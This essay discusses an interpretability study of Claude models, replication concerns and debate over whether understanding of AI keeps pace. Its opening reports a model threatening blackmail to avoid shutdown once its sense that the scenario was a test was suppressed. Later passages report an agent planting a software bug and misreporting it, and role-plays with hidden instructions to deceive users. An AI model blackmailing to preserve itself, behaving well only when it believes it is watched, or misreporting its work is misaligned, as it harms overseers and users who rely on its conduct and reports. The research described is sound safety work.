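In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant in an artificial scenario and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Without intervention, it never threatened blackmail, and the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When researchers suppressed the directions for such words, it threatened blackmail some of the time.

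This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it treated the scenario as a test. Removing unrelated directions might also make a model behave worse, so the strength of this evidence depends on how the two effects compare. But the experiment shows how internal evidence can change what we conclude from a safety test. Someone who saw only that the model never attempted blackmail would have been too confident about how it would act in a real company.

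Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to design a training method. They interrupted 10,000 tasks partway through and trained Haiku 4.5 to write down the ethical principles that applied. They did not train it on how to continue the tasks. If a model reasons with things it might say, this training should also affect its behaviour when nobody interrupts it.

One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself. The model had to write a progress report, and another language model scored the report from 0 for openly admitting this to 1 for presenting the planted bug as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing 176 J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's average to 0.22. The same suppression left the original model at 0.25, so the improvement seems to have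 depended on what the training had added.

A second test gave weaker support. In 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and suppressing related directions raised it to 0.23. The suppression also raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the increase may be unrelated to the training.

### Who can check

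Without Claude's weights, outsiders can't repeat the spider swap on Sonnet 4.5 or run controls the researchers didn't think of. Van Duijn and colleagues find developers' studies insightful but warn that they raise questions about independent replication. A developer also has a commercial interest in how its models appear, although Anthropic published the unflattering blackmail result.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they helped develop the version of the workspace theory that inspired much of the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they say that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic,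 and that the study changed partly in response. The exchange probably improved the work, and they know the theory better than almost anyone. But their commentary doesn't repeat the experiment, and people who developed a theory may be quick to see it confirmed.

Anthropic also released code for the J-lens and helped set up a public demonstration on models with published weights. *J-Space*, an article published on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on one of these models. The article concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

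Replications on open-weight models can show whether a method works outside the lab that invented it, but they can't confirm the 70% figure for Sonnet 4.5. They can also correct an interpretation, as Lederman and Mahowald did when they repeated Lindsey's injection experiment. Outsiders can also run the J-lens on the same architecture with random weights to see how often it still produces sensible-looking lists of words.

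A developer could let independent researchers run experiments on a closed model without publishing its weights. They could then check the original result, but other researchers would still have to trust the few who had access.

### Is understanding catching up?

Researchers disagree about how quickly they are reducing what remains unmeasured in current models. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, writing for the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed as a working hypothesis that most neurons are legible with modern tools. This sounds surprising because when GPT-4 was used to describe GPT-2's neurons in 2023, the descriptions captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

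Such a low figure could mean that most neurons have no clear meaning, or that GPT-4 was bad at describing them. If GPT-4 was the problem, newer models might describe many more neurons well. But some neurons would still respond to unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so a neuron has to help represent several. A longer description could list everything that activates such a neuron and so predict its activity well. That would make the neuron legible if the word means that we can predict its activity, but not if it means that the neuron stands for a single concept.

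Anyone with a recent open-weight model could test the hypothesis. They would pick neurons at random, describe each one based on its activity in some texts, and use the description to predict its activity in other texts. They should also run the test on a network with random weights as a control.

Even if most neurons passed, researchers would still have to explain how they work together. Nikankin and colleagues could label most of the arithmetic neurons they examined, but researchers still don't agree on how language models add. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* points out that the field has found circuits as well as meaningful patterns in activations. These discoveries are a reason to expect more, but they don't show what share of a large model's behaviour anyone can explain.

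Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warn that AI is advancing faster than our understanding of how it works, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. They add that AI's understanding of human behaviour keeps growing while our understanding of AI does not.

Cammarata could be right about neurons even if Horvitz and West are right about the gap. Suppose researchers can explain 10 of the 100 tasks that one model does, and later 30 of the 1,000 that its successor does. They can explain three times as many tasks as before, but the share they can explain has fallen from 10% to 3%. The experiments on Claude count against the claim that our understanding isn't growing at all. But nobody has counted explained and unexplained abilities, so the claim that understanding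 is falling behind is an expert judgement, not a measurement. It is plausible, given how little evidence exists about what happens inside agents.

Some people who build or study these systems say much the same. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" (quoted in SUFE's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*). Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, writes that "we hardly understand how it works". Amodei's admission carries some weight because companies usually benefit from appearing to be in control of their products. He wrote it more than a year before the J-lens study, which explained a little of how these models work. But most of the activity in the Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues studied lies outside the J-space.
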